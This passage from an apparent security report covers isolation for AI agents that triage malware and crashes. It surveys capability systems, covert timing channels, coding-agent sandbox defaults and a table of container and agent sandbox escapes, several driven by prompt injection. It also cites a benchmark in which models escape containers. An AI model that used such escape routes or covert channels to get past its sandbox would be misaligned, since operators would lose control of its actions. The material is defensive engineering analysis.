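The strongest guarantee for systems like CaMeL is noninterference, which means that changing the untrusted data cannot change any trusted result. A useful malware verdict cannot meet this standard because it must depend on the sample, which is the untrusted data. False claims in the sample can therefore influence the verdict through the same channel as real evidence.

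CapLite, a system built by Xu and colleagues, chooses every action that will change something before it reads any untrusted data. In tests, none of the 13,935 attacks made it take an action the attacker wanted. But the researchers acknowledge that hostile text can still alter the final answer, and they excluded attacks whose only goal was to put a sentence there. Such an attack may be a nuisance for an agent that books travel, but it is more serious for one that triages malware, because the final answer is all that agent produces.

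A better verdict requires evidence of what the file does when it runs. *ALIBI* changes how a file describes itself but not what it does, so a record of the program stealing passwords would contradict the false description. However, malware may detect the sandbox and avoid doing anything harmful there. A legitimate security product may also do many of the same things as malware, so behavior is hard to judge without knowing who made the program.

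REMnux has one tool that checks whether a program's code refers to a given piece of text, and another that separates findings based on code from those based only on text or other data. These could help the analyst give less weight to a cover story that no code uses. The check can miss references, so REMnux does not label such text unused. An attacker could also add code that refers to the story. Nobody appears to have tested these tools against *ALIBI*.

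Operators can also treat the two kinds of error differently. They might let a claim inside a sample make a verdict more severe, but let only independently verified facts make it less severe. This rule would send more legitimate programs to human analysts. The extra review is probably worthwhile for a service that decides which files employees may open, but a service that sorts millions of mostly harmless files may not be able to handle it.

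### Working from detonation reports alone

An operator could avoid many of these risks by giving the agent no access to the sandbox. Conventional software would run each sample and write a report, and the agent would only read the report. The agent then could not damage the sandbox, change its network settings or copy files out of it.

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models do this kind of reading. The team, from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, detonated Windows malware of five types, including ransomware and password stealers. They used a language model to help write 609 multiple-choice questions about the resulting reports, and experts checked and edited the questions. A question could have up to ten options and several correct answers. A model scored on a question only if it chose all the correct answers and no others.

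The models answered 23% to 34% of the questions fully correctly, while random guessing would score about 0.6%. Models designed to reason at length did not have the large advantage they have in mathematics and programming. Shortening the reports had little effect on scores, so the amount of text was probably not the only difficulty.

The strict scoring may understate how useful the models are in practice, because an answer that identified four of five correct behaviors would score zero but could still help an analyst. The scores are also from 2025 and from models older than GPT-5, so they probably understate what current models can do. Deason and colleagues warn against reading the scores as a forecast of accuracy in real work.

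The test also did not measure how much a model loses by having only a report, which matters for the choice between the two designs. Such a model cannot run the sample again for longer, allow a blocked connection or look at the program's memory. The crash-triage comparison described earlier suggests that this loss can be large.

A detonation report also contains plenty of text the attacker chose, including file names, commands and website addresses. Removing the sandbox protects the machines from a misled agent, but this text can still influence the agent's verdict.

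A reasonable compromise is to let a report-only agent handle the clear cases and pass the rest to an agent that can run more tests. Fixed rules should determine which files are passed on, such as any sample that stopped early or tried to reach a server that did not respond. If the report-only agent made that decision, a cover story in the malware could persuade it that no more tests were needed.

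## Capability-based operating systems: granting only the access a task needs

When an analyst starts a debugger on Windows or Linux, the debugger normally gets the analyst's own access. It can open the analyst's email, login keys and other case files, although it needs none of them to examine a crash. Containers and separate accounts remove some of that access. In a capability-based operating system, a new program can reach only what its caller gives it, so the debugger starts without that access.

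A capability is an unforgeable reference that names an object and grants specific rights over it, such as the right to read one file. This sense is stricter than CaMeL's and unrelated to Linux's "capabilities", which are portions of the administrator's power. The idea dates from the 1960s, and Shapiro (2004) joked in *Thinking About Capabilities* that critics had conclusively discredited it two or three times a decade since.

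### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. The system can stop the program from reading the customer's other files, but the program might still pass the data to the program's owner. Unlike wrong answers, which give the customer evidence for a complaint, a leak usually leaves no sign.

Some leaks are obvious, such as writing to a file in the owner's directory. Others use mechanisms that weren't meant for communication. Suppose the system doesn't let one program write a file while another is reading it. The confined program can hold a file open for reading to signal a one and close it to signal a zero, and a partner program can read the bit by trying to open the same file for writing. With two more files to synchronize them, the programs can send any amount of data.

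The confined program can also signal a partner by varying how much it computes and how often it uses the disk, which changes the machine's speed. The signal is noisy, but Lampson points out that a suitable code will get the data through as long as the effect is not zero. He called this a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended to carry information at all.

Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would stop these leaks, but it would also prevent nearly all useful work, since even reading a file requires a call to the operating system. Lampson's more practical rule lets the program call others that are trusted or are themselves confined. The caller should also fix anything the program could vary to send a signal. For example, the program's owner gets a copy of the bill, so the caller should set the price in advance. To hide changes in load, the system might slow the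 program down or add pointless disk activity. If that is too inefficient, the caller can accept a limit on how many bits leak.

An analyst who detonates malware has much the same problem, except that the malware's author takes the place of the program's owner. The fixed-format results described earlier are one way to apply Lampson's last suggestion.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident, involving no malicious program, that happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of its Fortran compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept a record, in its own directory, of which language features people used, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file for debugging output,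 and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the records.

The compiler's code had been correct until somebody added the permission. Making it reject the billing file by name would not have protected the other sensitive files in the directory, and rejecting the whole directory would have blocked people with a good reason to write there. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler specify whether it was using its own permission or the user's. Some programs soon needed more than two choices, and the rules for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

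Hardy's solution gives the compiler a capability for the statistics file and has each user supply a capability for the debugging output. Users without access to the billing file cannot supply a capability for it. The compiler no longer handles file names, so it cannot apply its own permission to a file that a user named.

An AI agent that holds a company's logins and reads text from strangers is in a similar position to Tymshare's compiler, as the security vendor Semgrep argues in *Security Like It's 1977* (2026). The comparison is limited because the compiler could not tell its two permissions apart, whereas hostile text can persuade an agent to misuse a permission its job requires. Capabilities can reduce the number of permissions an agent could misuse, but they cannot improve its judgment about how to use the ones it still has.

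### Passing the file instead of its name

In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro illustrate the difference with two Unix commands that copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the shell (the program that reads the user's commands) passes two names to `cp`. Because `cp` opens the files itself, it needs permission to open any file the user might name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files and passes `cat` two file descriptors, numbers that stand for the open files. `cat` could do this job with no other access, but an ordinary system still gives it all of the user's access. A capability system would remove that extra access.

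Miller and Shapiro distinguish a program's permissions, the actions it can take directly, from its authority, which also includes whatever it can get other programs to do. A package scanner with no permission to use the internet may still be able to send data out through a proxy, and an operator who checks only permissions will miss this.

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* that capabilities can confine a program, because a program can pass a capability only to another program it can already contact. If no chain of references leads out of a group of programs, none of them can give an outsider access. Critics had argued for years that confinement was impossible because any holder could pass a copy to somebody else. They also objected that nobody could take a capability back. An owner can keep the ability to withdraw access by handing over a capability for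 a small forwarding program, which passes requests on to the file until the owner switches it off. Switching it off also cuts off anyone who received a copy.

Capabilities and ordinary access lists differ in how permissions change as programs run and pass access to one another, although they can look like two ways of writing the same table of who may use what. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, proved in a formal model that the two approaches are fundamentally different.

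### EROS: checking a program before it starts

EROS was a research operating system that used capabilities for everything, including memory and running programs. It followed KeyKOS, which Hardy's company had built. The EROS kernel stored capabilities separately from ordinary data, so a program could use the capabilities it held but could not forge new ones.

*The EROS Constructor* (Shapiro, 2005) explains how a user can check what an untrusted program will have access to before running it. The developer loads the program into a constructor, a trusted piece of system software that starts copies of it. The developer then adds the capabilities each copy should start with and seals the constructor, after which nobody can add more. A user who wants a copy supplies the storage and processor time. Before starting the copy, the user can query the constructor to find out whether it would hold any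 capability to the outside world other than those the user provides. If it would not, the program starts with no connection to its developer.

A starting capability passes this test if it is read-only and everything the program can reach through it is also read-only. A read-only folder might contain a capability that allows writing, so EROS has "weak" capabilities. Any capability a program fetches through a weak one becomes weak and read-only. A constructor for another confined program also passes. A capability for sending messages to an ordinary process fails, because the kernel cannot check what that process would do with the messages.

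The user also has to know that the constructor is genuine. The system component that creates all constructors can confirm this. Shapiro concedes that an attacker could defeat the check by replacing both with fakes, but considers this hard to arrange.

According to a reading list from the Cambridge Computer Laboratory, Shapiro and Weber's *Verifying the EROS Confinement Mechanism* (2000) proves that EROS uses a correct test of confinement. The proof covers the design, but nobody verified the code that implements it, and Shapiro wrote in his 2004 slides that nobody would. A programming mistake in the kernel could therefore still have let a confined program out.

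In a later message to the same mailing list, Shapiro (2005) stated that EROS could not fully confine data. A program can leak a password bit by bit through its effect on the machine's load, but it cannot leak a capability this way because the receiver cannot turn bits into one. Systems where a capability is just a secret string lack this protection. For example, ClusterFuzz gives its fuzzing machines signed URLs, and anyone who learns one can use it until it expires.

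A program that holds a real capability could also use it for an outsider who sends requests over the covert channel. Shapiro notes, in a passage Brunswick (2005) quotes from the same discussion, that this ends when somebody kills the program. But a thief who steals a password keeps access even after the operator deletes the worker, as the compromised package scanner showed.

Shapiro, Smith and Farber (1999) compared the basic operations of EROS, a capability-based system, with similar ones in Linux and found their speeds generally comparable. A bigger obstacle was that users would have needed software written or adapted for EROS.

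### Capsicum: adding capabilities to FreeBSD

Watson, Anderson and colleagues tried to reduce that burden in *Capsicum* (2010) by adding capabilities to FreeBSD, an established Unix system. Existing programs run as before, and developers can convert them one at a time. FreeBSD has since adopted Capsicum.

A converted program opens the files and connections it needs and then enters capability mode. After that, it cannot open anything by a system-wide name, such as a file path, network address or process number. Any program it starts has the same restriction, and none of them can lift it.

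Unix file descriptors resemble capabilities, because a program cannot invent one but can pass one to another program. But they grant too much access, since even a program with a read-only descriptor can change the file's permission settings. Capsicum wraps the descriptor in a capability that lists which of about 60 operations are allowed. A capability for a directory lets the program open files beneath it. Capsicum rejects any path that contains `..`, the Unix name for the parent directory, because two cooperating sandboxes could otherwise rearrange directories during a lookup and reach files outside the permitted directory.

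The team converted four programs.

| Program | Purpose | Change | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| tcpdump | Displays network traffic | 2 lines, or about 10 with tighter limits | It could no longer look up the names of machines |
| dhclient | Obtains a network address | 2 lines | It kept rights it did not need, such as sending any message to the system log |
| gzip | Compresses files | 409 lines, about 16% more code | One setting did not reach the sandboxed part |
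| Chromium | Web browser | About 100 lines | It needed a different kind of shared memory |

The number of lines changed is a poor measure of how hard it is to adapt a program to capability mode. tcpdump needed only two new lines to enter it, but a standard library then tried to open a settings file it could no longer access. The developers fixed this by moving name lookups to a separate program. In gzip, the sandboxed part never received the user's compression level, so it used the wrong one. The mistake first appeared as a surprising gain in speed, and no compiler would have caught it. Chromium needed few changes because Google's engineers had already split it into processes designed to run with restricted access.

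System calls that use capabilities were a few percent slower than ordinary ones, and running gzip's compression in a sandbox added a fixed 2.4 milliseconds. That delay is negligible when compressing a large file. In the earlier fuzzing example, where each test takes one millisecond, adding it to every input would cut the rate from 1,000 inputs a second to about 290. A full sandbox reset allows only ten a second, but capability sandboxing protects less because all the sandboxed processes share the same kernel.

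Capsicum's trusted computing base includes the whole FreeBSD kernel. Hostile code in capability mode has fewer system calls to attack, but a flaw in any remaining call could give it control of the machine.

### seL4: what the proofs cover

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it handles only a few basic jobs, such as memory and communication between programs, and leaves file systems and most device drivers to ordinary programs. Programs use capabilities to reach everything it controls. Its developers wrote a mathematical specification of its behavior and then proved, with software that checks each step, that the kernel's code follows it. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe how they later extended this work to security properties and to the compiled program.

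| Property | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|
| Functional correctness | The C code does what the specification describes and nothing else |
| Binary correctness | The compiled kernel does what the C code does |
| Integrity | A program cannot change data without authorization |
| Confidentiality | A program cannot learn another program's information without authorization |
| Availability | A program cannot interfere with another's use of resources |
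| Correct initialization | The system starts with exactly the access that its designers wrote down |

Binary correctness matters because compilers have bugs, so a correct C program can still compile to an incorrect binary (Heiser, 2026). Functional correctness rules out classes of kernel flaw, including buffer overflows, so a fuzzer such as syzkaller should find no way to corrupt the kernel's memory through bugs in the verified code.

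According to seL4's summary of its proofs, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since the developers completed the proof in 2009. People have found defects in versions that the proofs don't cover, such as those that run on several processor cores, and small defects in the parts that the proofs assume are correct.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists those parts. They include about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors and 1,200 lines that run at startup. The proofs also assume that the hardware works as its makers describe and that the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly. The release notes for version 16.0.0, which seL4 (2026) published in July, show why these assumptions need testing. The developers fixed a possible kernel crash in cache operations on older Arm processors, where the kernel had failed to check that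 a piece of memory was still in use.

Devices are a larger gap, because many network cards and disk controllers can read and write memory directly, without going through the processor. The proofs assume that such devices are either absent or well behaved, so a faulty driver could tell a network card to overwrite the kernel. A hardware unit called an IOMMU can restrict each device's access, but seL4's *Verified Configurations* states that none of the verified versions takes it into account. According to NICTA (2013), the Australian research institute behind seL4, the original confidentiality proof also required that devices not interrupt the processor and that the system not change the channels between its isolated parts while it ran.

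The properties in the table also vary by processor. *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* announced the first confidentiality proof for the 64-bit Arm version. An operator who wants the benefit of the proofs has to run seL4 with hardware and settings from the list of verified versions.

### CHERI: limits on each pointer

CHERI is a processor design that applies capabilities within a single program. In C and C++, a pointer is usually just a memory address. A program that miscalculates the address may read or overwrite unrelated data, and most memory-corruption attacks start with such a mistake. Neumann and Watson (2010) proposed adding capability registers, capability instructions and tagged memory to an existing type of processor, in a way that allowed gradual adoption by developers.

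A CHERI pointer specifies which range of memory it may reach and which operations it allows, and the processor checks both each time the program uses it. The processor also keeps a hidden tag for each pointer. If the program overwrites part of the pointer with ordinary data, the processor clears the tag and the pointer stops working. An attacker who controls some of the program's memory therefore can't turn those bytes into a usable pointer.

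If a hostile image made a library write past the end of a memory buffer, a CHERI processor would stop the program at that write. The attacker would gain nothing further, and the triage agent would see where the mistake happened instead of where the damage later appeared. By default, CHERI does not catch a write that runs over from one field of a record into the next, because the limits cover the whole record. It also cannot recognize a malicious program, although it can confine one to the memory it receives.

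To get this protection, developers have to recompile their programs and sometimes change the code. CHERI pointers on 64-bit machines are twice the usual size, so programs with many pointers need more memory and can run noticeably slower, while programs that mostly do arithmetic are barely affected. Arm began distributing Morello, a prototype CHERI processor, to researchers in 2022, but it was never a commercial product, and its speed is only a rough guide to what a finished chip would achieve. Commercial work since then has concentrated on small embedded processors rather than the servers that a malware laboratory or fuzzing service would use.

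### A crash-triage worker with three capabilities

Suppose a worker needs only to read one crashing image, run one debugger and add to one report. A trusted launcher can set up this access. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of UT Austin course slides, suggests a similar approach for Hardy's compiler. The launcher opens the image for reading only and creates a report channel that accepts new entries up to a fixed total size but doesn't allow changes to old ones. It also prepares a debugger with read-only copies of the image library and the test program. It then passes the worker capabilities for the image, the report channel and the debugger, and no others.

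The debugger is the hardest of these to grant safely. GDB can run shell commands and Python scripts, so running it with the analyst's access would effectively give the worker that access. By Lampson's rule about called programs, the debugger has to run under the same restrictions as the worker. Running the debugger under Capsicum would take some porting, because debuggers usually find their target by process number, which capability mode hides.

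If the image takes over the worker, the attacker can do the following.

| Action | Ordinary process in the analyst's account | Worker with three capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Read the crashing image | Yes | Yes |
| Read login keys and other crash files | Yes | No |
| Change or delete earlier reports | Yes | No |
| Connect to other machines | Yes, unless a firewall prevents it | No |
| Start other programs | Yes | Only the debugger |
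| Put false or misleading text in the report | Yes | Yes |
| Use up memory and processor time | Often the whole machine's | Up to a limit |
| Attack the kernel | Yes | Yes, through fewer system calls |
| Signal to another program by timing | Yes | Yes |

In EROS, the launcher supplies a program's storage and processor time, so the resource limit is part of the design. With Capsicum, the operator has to set that limit separately.

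The worker protects the analyst's files well but does little to protect the report, so software that reads the report must still treat it as hostile.

The table also omits the connection to the language model. An agent running inside the worker would need a fourth capability to reach the model, and an attacker could use that capability to send the crashing image to the model's provider. The image may reveal an unfixed vulnerability. An agent running outside the worker needs only a capability to send it commands and read its output. If that agent is misled, the operator can cut it off by switching off one forwarding program.

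### Old tools, Windows malware and bad grants

Most analysis tools expect an ordinary Linux or Windows system, with file paths, helper programs and a network. The four Capsicum conversions were relatively easy because the programs stayed on their original system. On seL4, developers also have to supply the file system, drivers and network software. Trustworthy Systems' *TS News* (2025) shows that much of this work was still unfinished. In November 2025 the research group, which develops seL4 at the University of New South Wales, released a firewall for LionsOS, an operating system based on seL4. It described the firewall's functions as "very limited" and hoped volunteers would help make the firewall good enough for the group's own network.

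Windows malware is harder to accommodate than old tools because analysts can't have it ported. A sample that steals browser passwords needs Windows, a browser and some passwords that look real. If the system refused most of its requests, the sample would fail early and the analyst would learn little, as happens on a closed network. It therefore needs broad access to a whole Windows machine. Capabilities can control what enters and leaves that machine, but they won't restrict what the sample does inside it.

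Even when software runs well under these systems, somebody has to decide what access to grant it. If the launcher gives the triage worker a folder of all open crash reports instead of one image, seL4 will enforce that grant, and every proof will still hold. The security vendor whose scanner leaked its credentials would have lost them on seL4 too if its engineers had given the scanner the same credentials. In a keynote abstract for the seL4 Summit (2026), Anjana Rajan warns that the whole system may remain unpredictable even when each component behaves as proved.

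Capabilities make such mistakes easier to find. On an ordinary machine, a scanner may have credentials only because somebody once left them in a settings file, whereas in a capability system somebody has to give them to the scanner. On seL4, developers can describe the starting access in a separate language, and a program then sets up the system to match, so a reviewer can read one description instead of searching the machine. This helps most with access that nobody meant to give. It would not have stopped GQ's operators from letting their bots send a test email, because they allowed it deliberately.

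### Timing leaks

The covert channel through the machine's load affects all four designs. Programs on one processor share its caches, so one program can signal another by filling them, which slows the other program slightly. seL4's confidentiality proof covers the storage that the kernel manages but not timing, so it does not rule out this channel.

Spectre, published in 2018, and similar attacks let hostile code use timing to extract data from another program on the same machine, even when that program is not trying to send anything. In a triage service, that program might be a worker holding another customer's unfixed vulnerability. These attacks make it less reassuring that, as Shapiro argued in 2005, covert channels let a program disclose its own secrets but not steal anyone else's, and so pose a limited danger.

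Researchers are working on time protection, in which the kernel can divide the caches between programs, clear shared parts of the processor when it switches from one program to another, and make each switch take the same time. This is close to Lampson's suggestion of slowing a program down to hide its activity, and it also leaves the machine doing less useful work. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* reports that the group has evaluated such mechanisms for seL4 and is still preparing them for formal proof.

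Until that work is complete, an operator can avoid most of the problem by running only one customer's files on a physical machine at a time and keeping secrets off it. If the machine also has no network access, a hostile program has nobody to signal to. This uses the hardware less efficiently, so it suits analyzing a few valuable crashes better than running a service that scans every new package.

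### Putting a verified kernel under an ordinary guest

In reply to the objections about old tools and Windows, supporters of seL4 say that an operator can run existing software unchanged in a virtual machine and use the verified kernel to separate that machine from everything else.

Trustworthy Systems' Makatea project aims to build a desktop system that runs each group of applications in its own virtual machine on seL4. In common hypervisors such as Xen and KVM, all the guests rely on the same hundreds of thousands of lines of code. In Makatea, each guest has its own monitor (the program that imitates its hardware), and the monitor has no control over the kernel.

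This would have limited the damage from VENOM, the floppy-disk flaw described earlier, which was in this kind of program. Malware that exploited it on an ordinary host could look for a way to reach the other virtual machines. On seL4, it would gain control of only its own guest's monitor, which has no capability for any other guest. The operator could then delete the guest and its monitor.

In HACMS, a DARPA research program, Boeing ran Linux virtual machines on seL4 in the mission computer of an unmanned helicopter. Professional attackers who started with control of one virtual machine could crash it but could not break out of it. This is encouraging, but a few attackers with limited time are a weaker test than a public service that accepts files from anyone.

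seL4's proofs do not yet cover what a Windows malware farm would need. Most Windows malware is built for 64-bit Intel and AMD processors. Klein's *configs*, an update to the list in seL4's code repository, lists the verified version for those processors without VT-x, the hardware support that virtual machines normally use. A farm could use the unverified version with VT-x and still have a much smaller kernel to trust than with Xen or KVM, but seL4's developers have found defects in the VT-x code.

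On 64-bit Arm, the verified version supports virtual machines, so it could run a Linux guest in which an agent triages crashes with its usual tools. The operator would have to run each kernel on a single processor core, because the proof for several cores is unfinished, and keep devices with direct memory access away from the guest. These limits matter less for crash triage than for a malware farm, because triage needs little more than an input file, a debugger and somewhere to write the report.

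## The containers and microVMs that hold today's agents

Few AI agents run on seL4 or any other capability system. Most run on ordinary macOS, Windows or Linux machines, inside one of the layers of isolation described at the start. To see how these layers differ, suppose an agent runs a hostile test program. The program tries to read the analyst's SSH key, a file that lets its holder log in to other machines. It then tries to connect to a website the analyst has never approved.

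### Operating-system restrictions in coding agents

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents that often run on a developer's computer and rely on restrictions built into its operating system. On macOS, both use Seatbelt, Apple's sandboxing framework, which checks each request from a process against a list of rules. On Linux, both use bubblewrap, a program that starts a command with a limited view of the computer's files and network.

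Linux also has Landlock, which lets a process give up access to files, and seccomp, which blocks chosen system calls. OpenAI's Codex relied on both in late 2025 (Willison, *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, 2025). It now uses bubblewrap with seccomp by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Codex can still fall back on Landlock, which is lighter but covers less (Vaughan, *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*, 2026).

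If the test program runs in Claude Code's sandbox and tries to read the SSH key, the operating system's kernel checks the request and, by default, allows it. According to Anthropic, sandboxed commands can write only to the project directory and a temporary directory, but they can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials. To block access to a file, the user has to add a rule. A rule in the sandbox settings hides the key only from commands, because Claude's built-in file-reading tool does not go through the sandbox. A permission rule that denies reading the key blocks both commands and that tool, because Claude Code also applies such rules to the sandbox.

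Claude Code's sandbox checks the network request more strictly. On Linux, the sandboxed command has no network connection, only a local channel to a proxy outside the sandbox. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. The proxy compares the website's name with a list of allowed names, which starts empty, and Claude Code normally asks the user about a new name. Codex turns off network access for commands by default. If the user turns it on, an optional proxy can limit where the commands connect.

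Claude Code's proxy allows or blocks a connection based on the hostname the program supplies, and does not normally inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that hostile code may be able to misstate its destination and reach a website that is not on the allowlist. Since version 2.1.284, the proxy also refuses an allowed hostname that resolves only to a local address. This blocks one route to the local service that gives cloud machines temporary keys, which is the same service that can expose a package scanner's credentials.

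### Defaults that assume a friendly project

Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless the user has set it to stop. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside. These defaults suit developers working on their own code, because some build tools don't work in the sandbox and the developer already trusts them. An analyst who opens a stranger's crash report has no such reason to trust its test program.

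The human check on these requests is weak. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of permission prompts and gave each one less attention as prompts increased. The sandbox cut prompts by 84%, which should leave people more attention for the rest. But Anthropic acknowledges that a command can still run outside the sandbox if the user is tired or a prompt injection is persuasive.

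Some people turn off the prompts so the agent can work unattended. Claude Code's proxy then also lets commands reach websites that are not on the list, unless the user has made the list strict. Anthropic advises running such sessions in a container, a virtual machine or a version of the sandbox that confines the whole agent, because the ordinary sandbox confines only shell commands.

Developers can turn off Codex's own sandbox and rely on a Docker development container to confine the agent, but OpenAI similarly advises them to do this only with trusted code. A malicious project could steal anything in the container, including the credentials Codex uses.

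An analyst who has to use one of these agents on a hostile file should therefore change the defaults or, better, run the whole agent in a disposable virtual machine. For Claude Code, the relevant settings turn the sandbox on, stop the program if the sandbox cannot start, prevent commands from being rerun outside it, and block websites that are not on an approved list. The agent can still read the analyst's files under these settings, and blocking that access requires separate rules.

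### The same two requests in a container, gVisor and Firecracker

Containers and virtual machines usually start with none of the analyst's files, so the analyst's SSH key is missing unless somebody copies or connects it. This is a better default for running hostile files than hiding sensitive files one by one. Different software handles the two requests in each design.

| Layer | What checks the file read | What checks the network request |
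|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's kernel, which shows the program only the container's files | The host's firewall, if the operator has set rules |
| gVisor | gVisor's own kernel, which can get files only from directories the operator has connected | gVisor's network software, then the host's firewall |
| Firecracker microVM | The guest's kernel, which can read only the virtual disks the operator has attached | The guest's kernel, then the host's firewall |

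A hostile program might attack any of the software that handles its requests. If it took over gVisor, seccomp would still limit the calls it could make to the host's kernel.

Anthropic runs code for its chat service, claude.ai, in gVisor containers on its own servers and deletes the files after each session. It found that gVisor and seccomp needed less attention than the newer software it had built around them, because both had withstood years of attacks.

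Firecracker, which Amazon built for its cloud services, runs a guest with its own Linux kernel. It emulates only a handful of devices and leaves out old ones such as the floppy-disk controller behind the VENOM flaw. To escape, the test program would usually have to take over the guest's kernel and then find a flaw in Firecracker or in the host kernel's virtualization code. The Firecracker process on the host runs under its own seccomp restrictions, which add another barrier.

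The firewall at the end of each network path does nothing until the operator gives it rules. By default, Docker lets a container connect to any website, and a microVM with a virtual network card is just as open unless the operator restricts its traffic on the host. The operator can also leave the card out, which suits an agent that runs outside the microVM and uses it only as a tool.

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop product for office work, uses a full virtual machine because its users cannot be expected to judge shell commands. The virtual machine can access only the folders the user shares. At first the agent also ran inside it, but when the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product was unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent to the host, while the code the agent executes still runs in the virtual machine. The company judged that this had little effect on security because the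 virtual machine still confines that code. But the agent on the host still reads text from hostile files, so it needs the limits described earlier for agents that run outside the sandbox.

### Flaws that let code out

Eight flaws disclosed since July 2025 show how code has been able to get past containers and coding-agent sandboxes.

| Disclosed | Component | Precondition | Effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
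| July 2025 | NVIDIA Container Toolkit | The host runs a container image that an attacker has prepared | Full control of the host | Version 1.17.8 |
| November 2025 | runc, which starts containers for Docker and similar tools (three related flaws) | The attacker influences how the container's files are connected, for example through an untrusted image | Full control of the host | Versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 |
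| February 2026 | Claude Code's sandbox on Linux | Hostile code runs in the sandbox and a project settings file does not yet exist | Commands run outside the sandbox after a restart | Versions after 2.1.1 |
| June 2026 | OpenClaude, an open-source coding agent | A prompt injection misleads the model under the default settings | Any command runs outside the sandbox | Version 0.5.1 |
| July 2026 | Cursor, a code editor with an agent | The agent can write a configuration file in the project | Commands run outside the sandbox | Version 3.0.0 |
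| July 2026 | Codex's command-line version | A misled agent uses a command on the "safe" list | A command treated as harmless makes changes | Version 0.95.0 |

In each of these flaws, software with more access trusted something that hostile code or a misled agent could influence. The attacker did not have to defeat the Linux kernel or a hypervisor. The 2015 flaw in Ubuntu's crash reporter worked much the same way.

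### Container flaws and who was exposed

The NVIDIA toolkit gives containers access to graphics processors, which many AI models need. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that the toolkit's setup program runs with administrator rights on the host and accepted settings from the container's image. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) likewise attributes the privilege escalation flaw to missing restrictions on those settings.

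Wiz was most concerned about cloud services where customers supply their own images and share a machine. A triage service that starts every worker from its own image would have been much less exposed, even if the files inside the worker were hostile. Most crash triage needs no graphics processor, so the operator can leave the toolkit out. If the agent uses a local model, that model can run on another machine.

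runc's maintainers gave a similar precondition for their three flaws. Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, says that the attacks depend on starting a container with unusual connections between directories, so operators who never run untrusted images were safe. But a Dockerfile, the list of instructions for building an image, can also request such connections. A service that builds images from strangers' Dockerfiles could therefore have lost its host before it tested a single input. This matters for the fuzzing systems described earlier, because outside projects supply their build instructions.

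Running runc itself with few privileges was the only workaround common to all three flaws. Separating the container's administrator account from the host's helped against two of them. AppArmor and SELinux, two security systems built into many versions of Linux, could not stop the most serious form of the third. Sarai also warned that the developers of crun and youki, two other programs for starting containers, had found similar mistakes in their code and were preparing fixes.

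*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, March 2026) introduced SandboxEscapeBench and found that leading models could often escape from containers with known weaknesses. A later update reports that Claude Mythos Preview performs so well that the public tasks no longer challenge it. Operators should therefore assume that a capable agent, whether misled or too persistent, can use any published flaw that hasn't been patched.

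Wiz recommends at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine, whenever customers share hardware, and that advice fits hostile files too. Virtual machines have also had serious flaws, as the malware farms showed, but an attacker who escapes a container inside a disposable virtual machine still has to escape the virtual machine.

### Files that act outside the sandbox

Most of the flaws in coding agents involved files that the agent could write and another program would later use. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) describes one such flaw in Claude Code. On Linux, the sandbox failed to protect the settings file if the file did not exist when the session started. Hostile code could create the file and add commands that Claude Code would run outside the sandbox at its next start. OSV, a public database of software flaws, lists affected versions up to 2.1.1.

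The mistake is easier to make with bubblewrap than with Seatbelt. Seatbelt checks its rules whenever a program tries to write, so a rule can cover a file that does not exist yet. Because bubblewrap arranges the files before the command starts, it can only protect files that already exist. Claude Code now puts an empty, read-only placeholder where a protected file is missing. On Linux, the separate version of the sandbox, which can confine the whole agent, still does not cover files in projects that a session creates or downloads. Anthropic advises users to review those files after an unattended run.

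Anthropic fixed another sandbox bypass in Claude Code version 2.1.88 on March 31, 2026. According to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions*, the flaw could have exposed credentials and other secrets when combined with a prompt injection. Anthropic reportedly did not mention the flaw in the release notes or add it to the public list of vulnerabilities. An operator who installs only updates with announced security fixes could have missed the fix.

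OpenClaude had a simpler flaw. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42074* (2026), its software let the model choose to run a command without the sandbox, and the default settings allowed this, although the developers' threat model treated the model as untrusted. A misled model could therefore bypass the sandbox meant to contain it.

In July 2026 the security company Pillar published seven findings about four coding agents. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* explains that tools outside the sandbox, such as an editor's Python extension, later read or ran files the agent had changed. A prompt injection in a project's documentation or packages could lead the agent to make those changes. Techzine reports that the vendors had confirmed and fixed most of the problems.

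Many of Pillar's findings are close to what this report calls an open path, because the agent was allowed to write the file. But the product's developers had left the path open, and few users could have known that editing a project file would run a command on their own machine. Fixing each tool separately is unlikely to be enough, because developers keep adding extensions that read project files automatically.

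A crash-triage service can avoid most of this risk by never opening a worker's project directory in an editor or agent on the host. It can copy out the report and the crashing input, treat both as hostile, and delete everything else.

### Airlock: moving the checks to a second virtual machine

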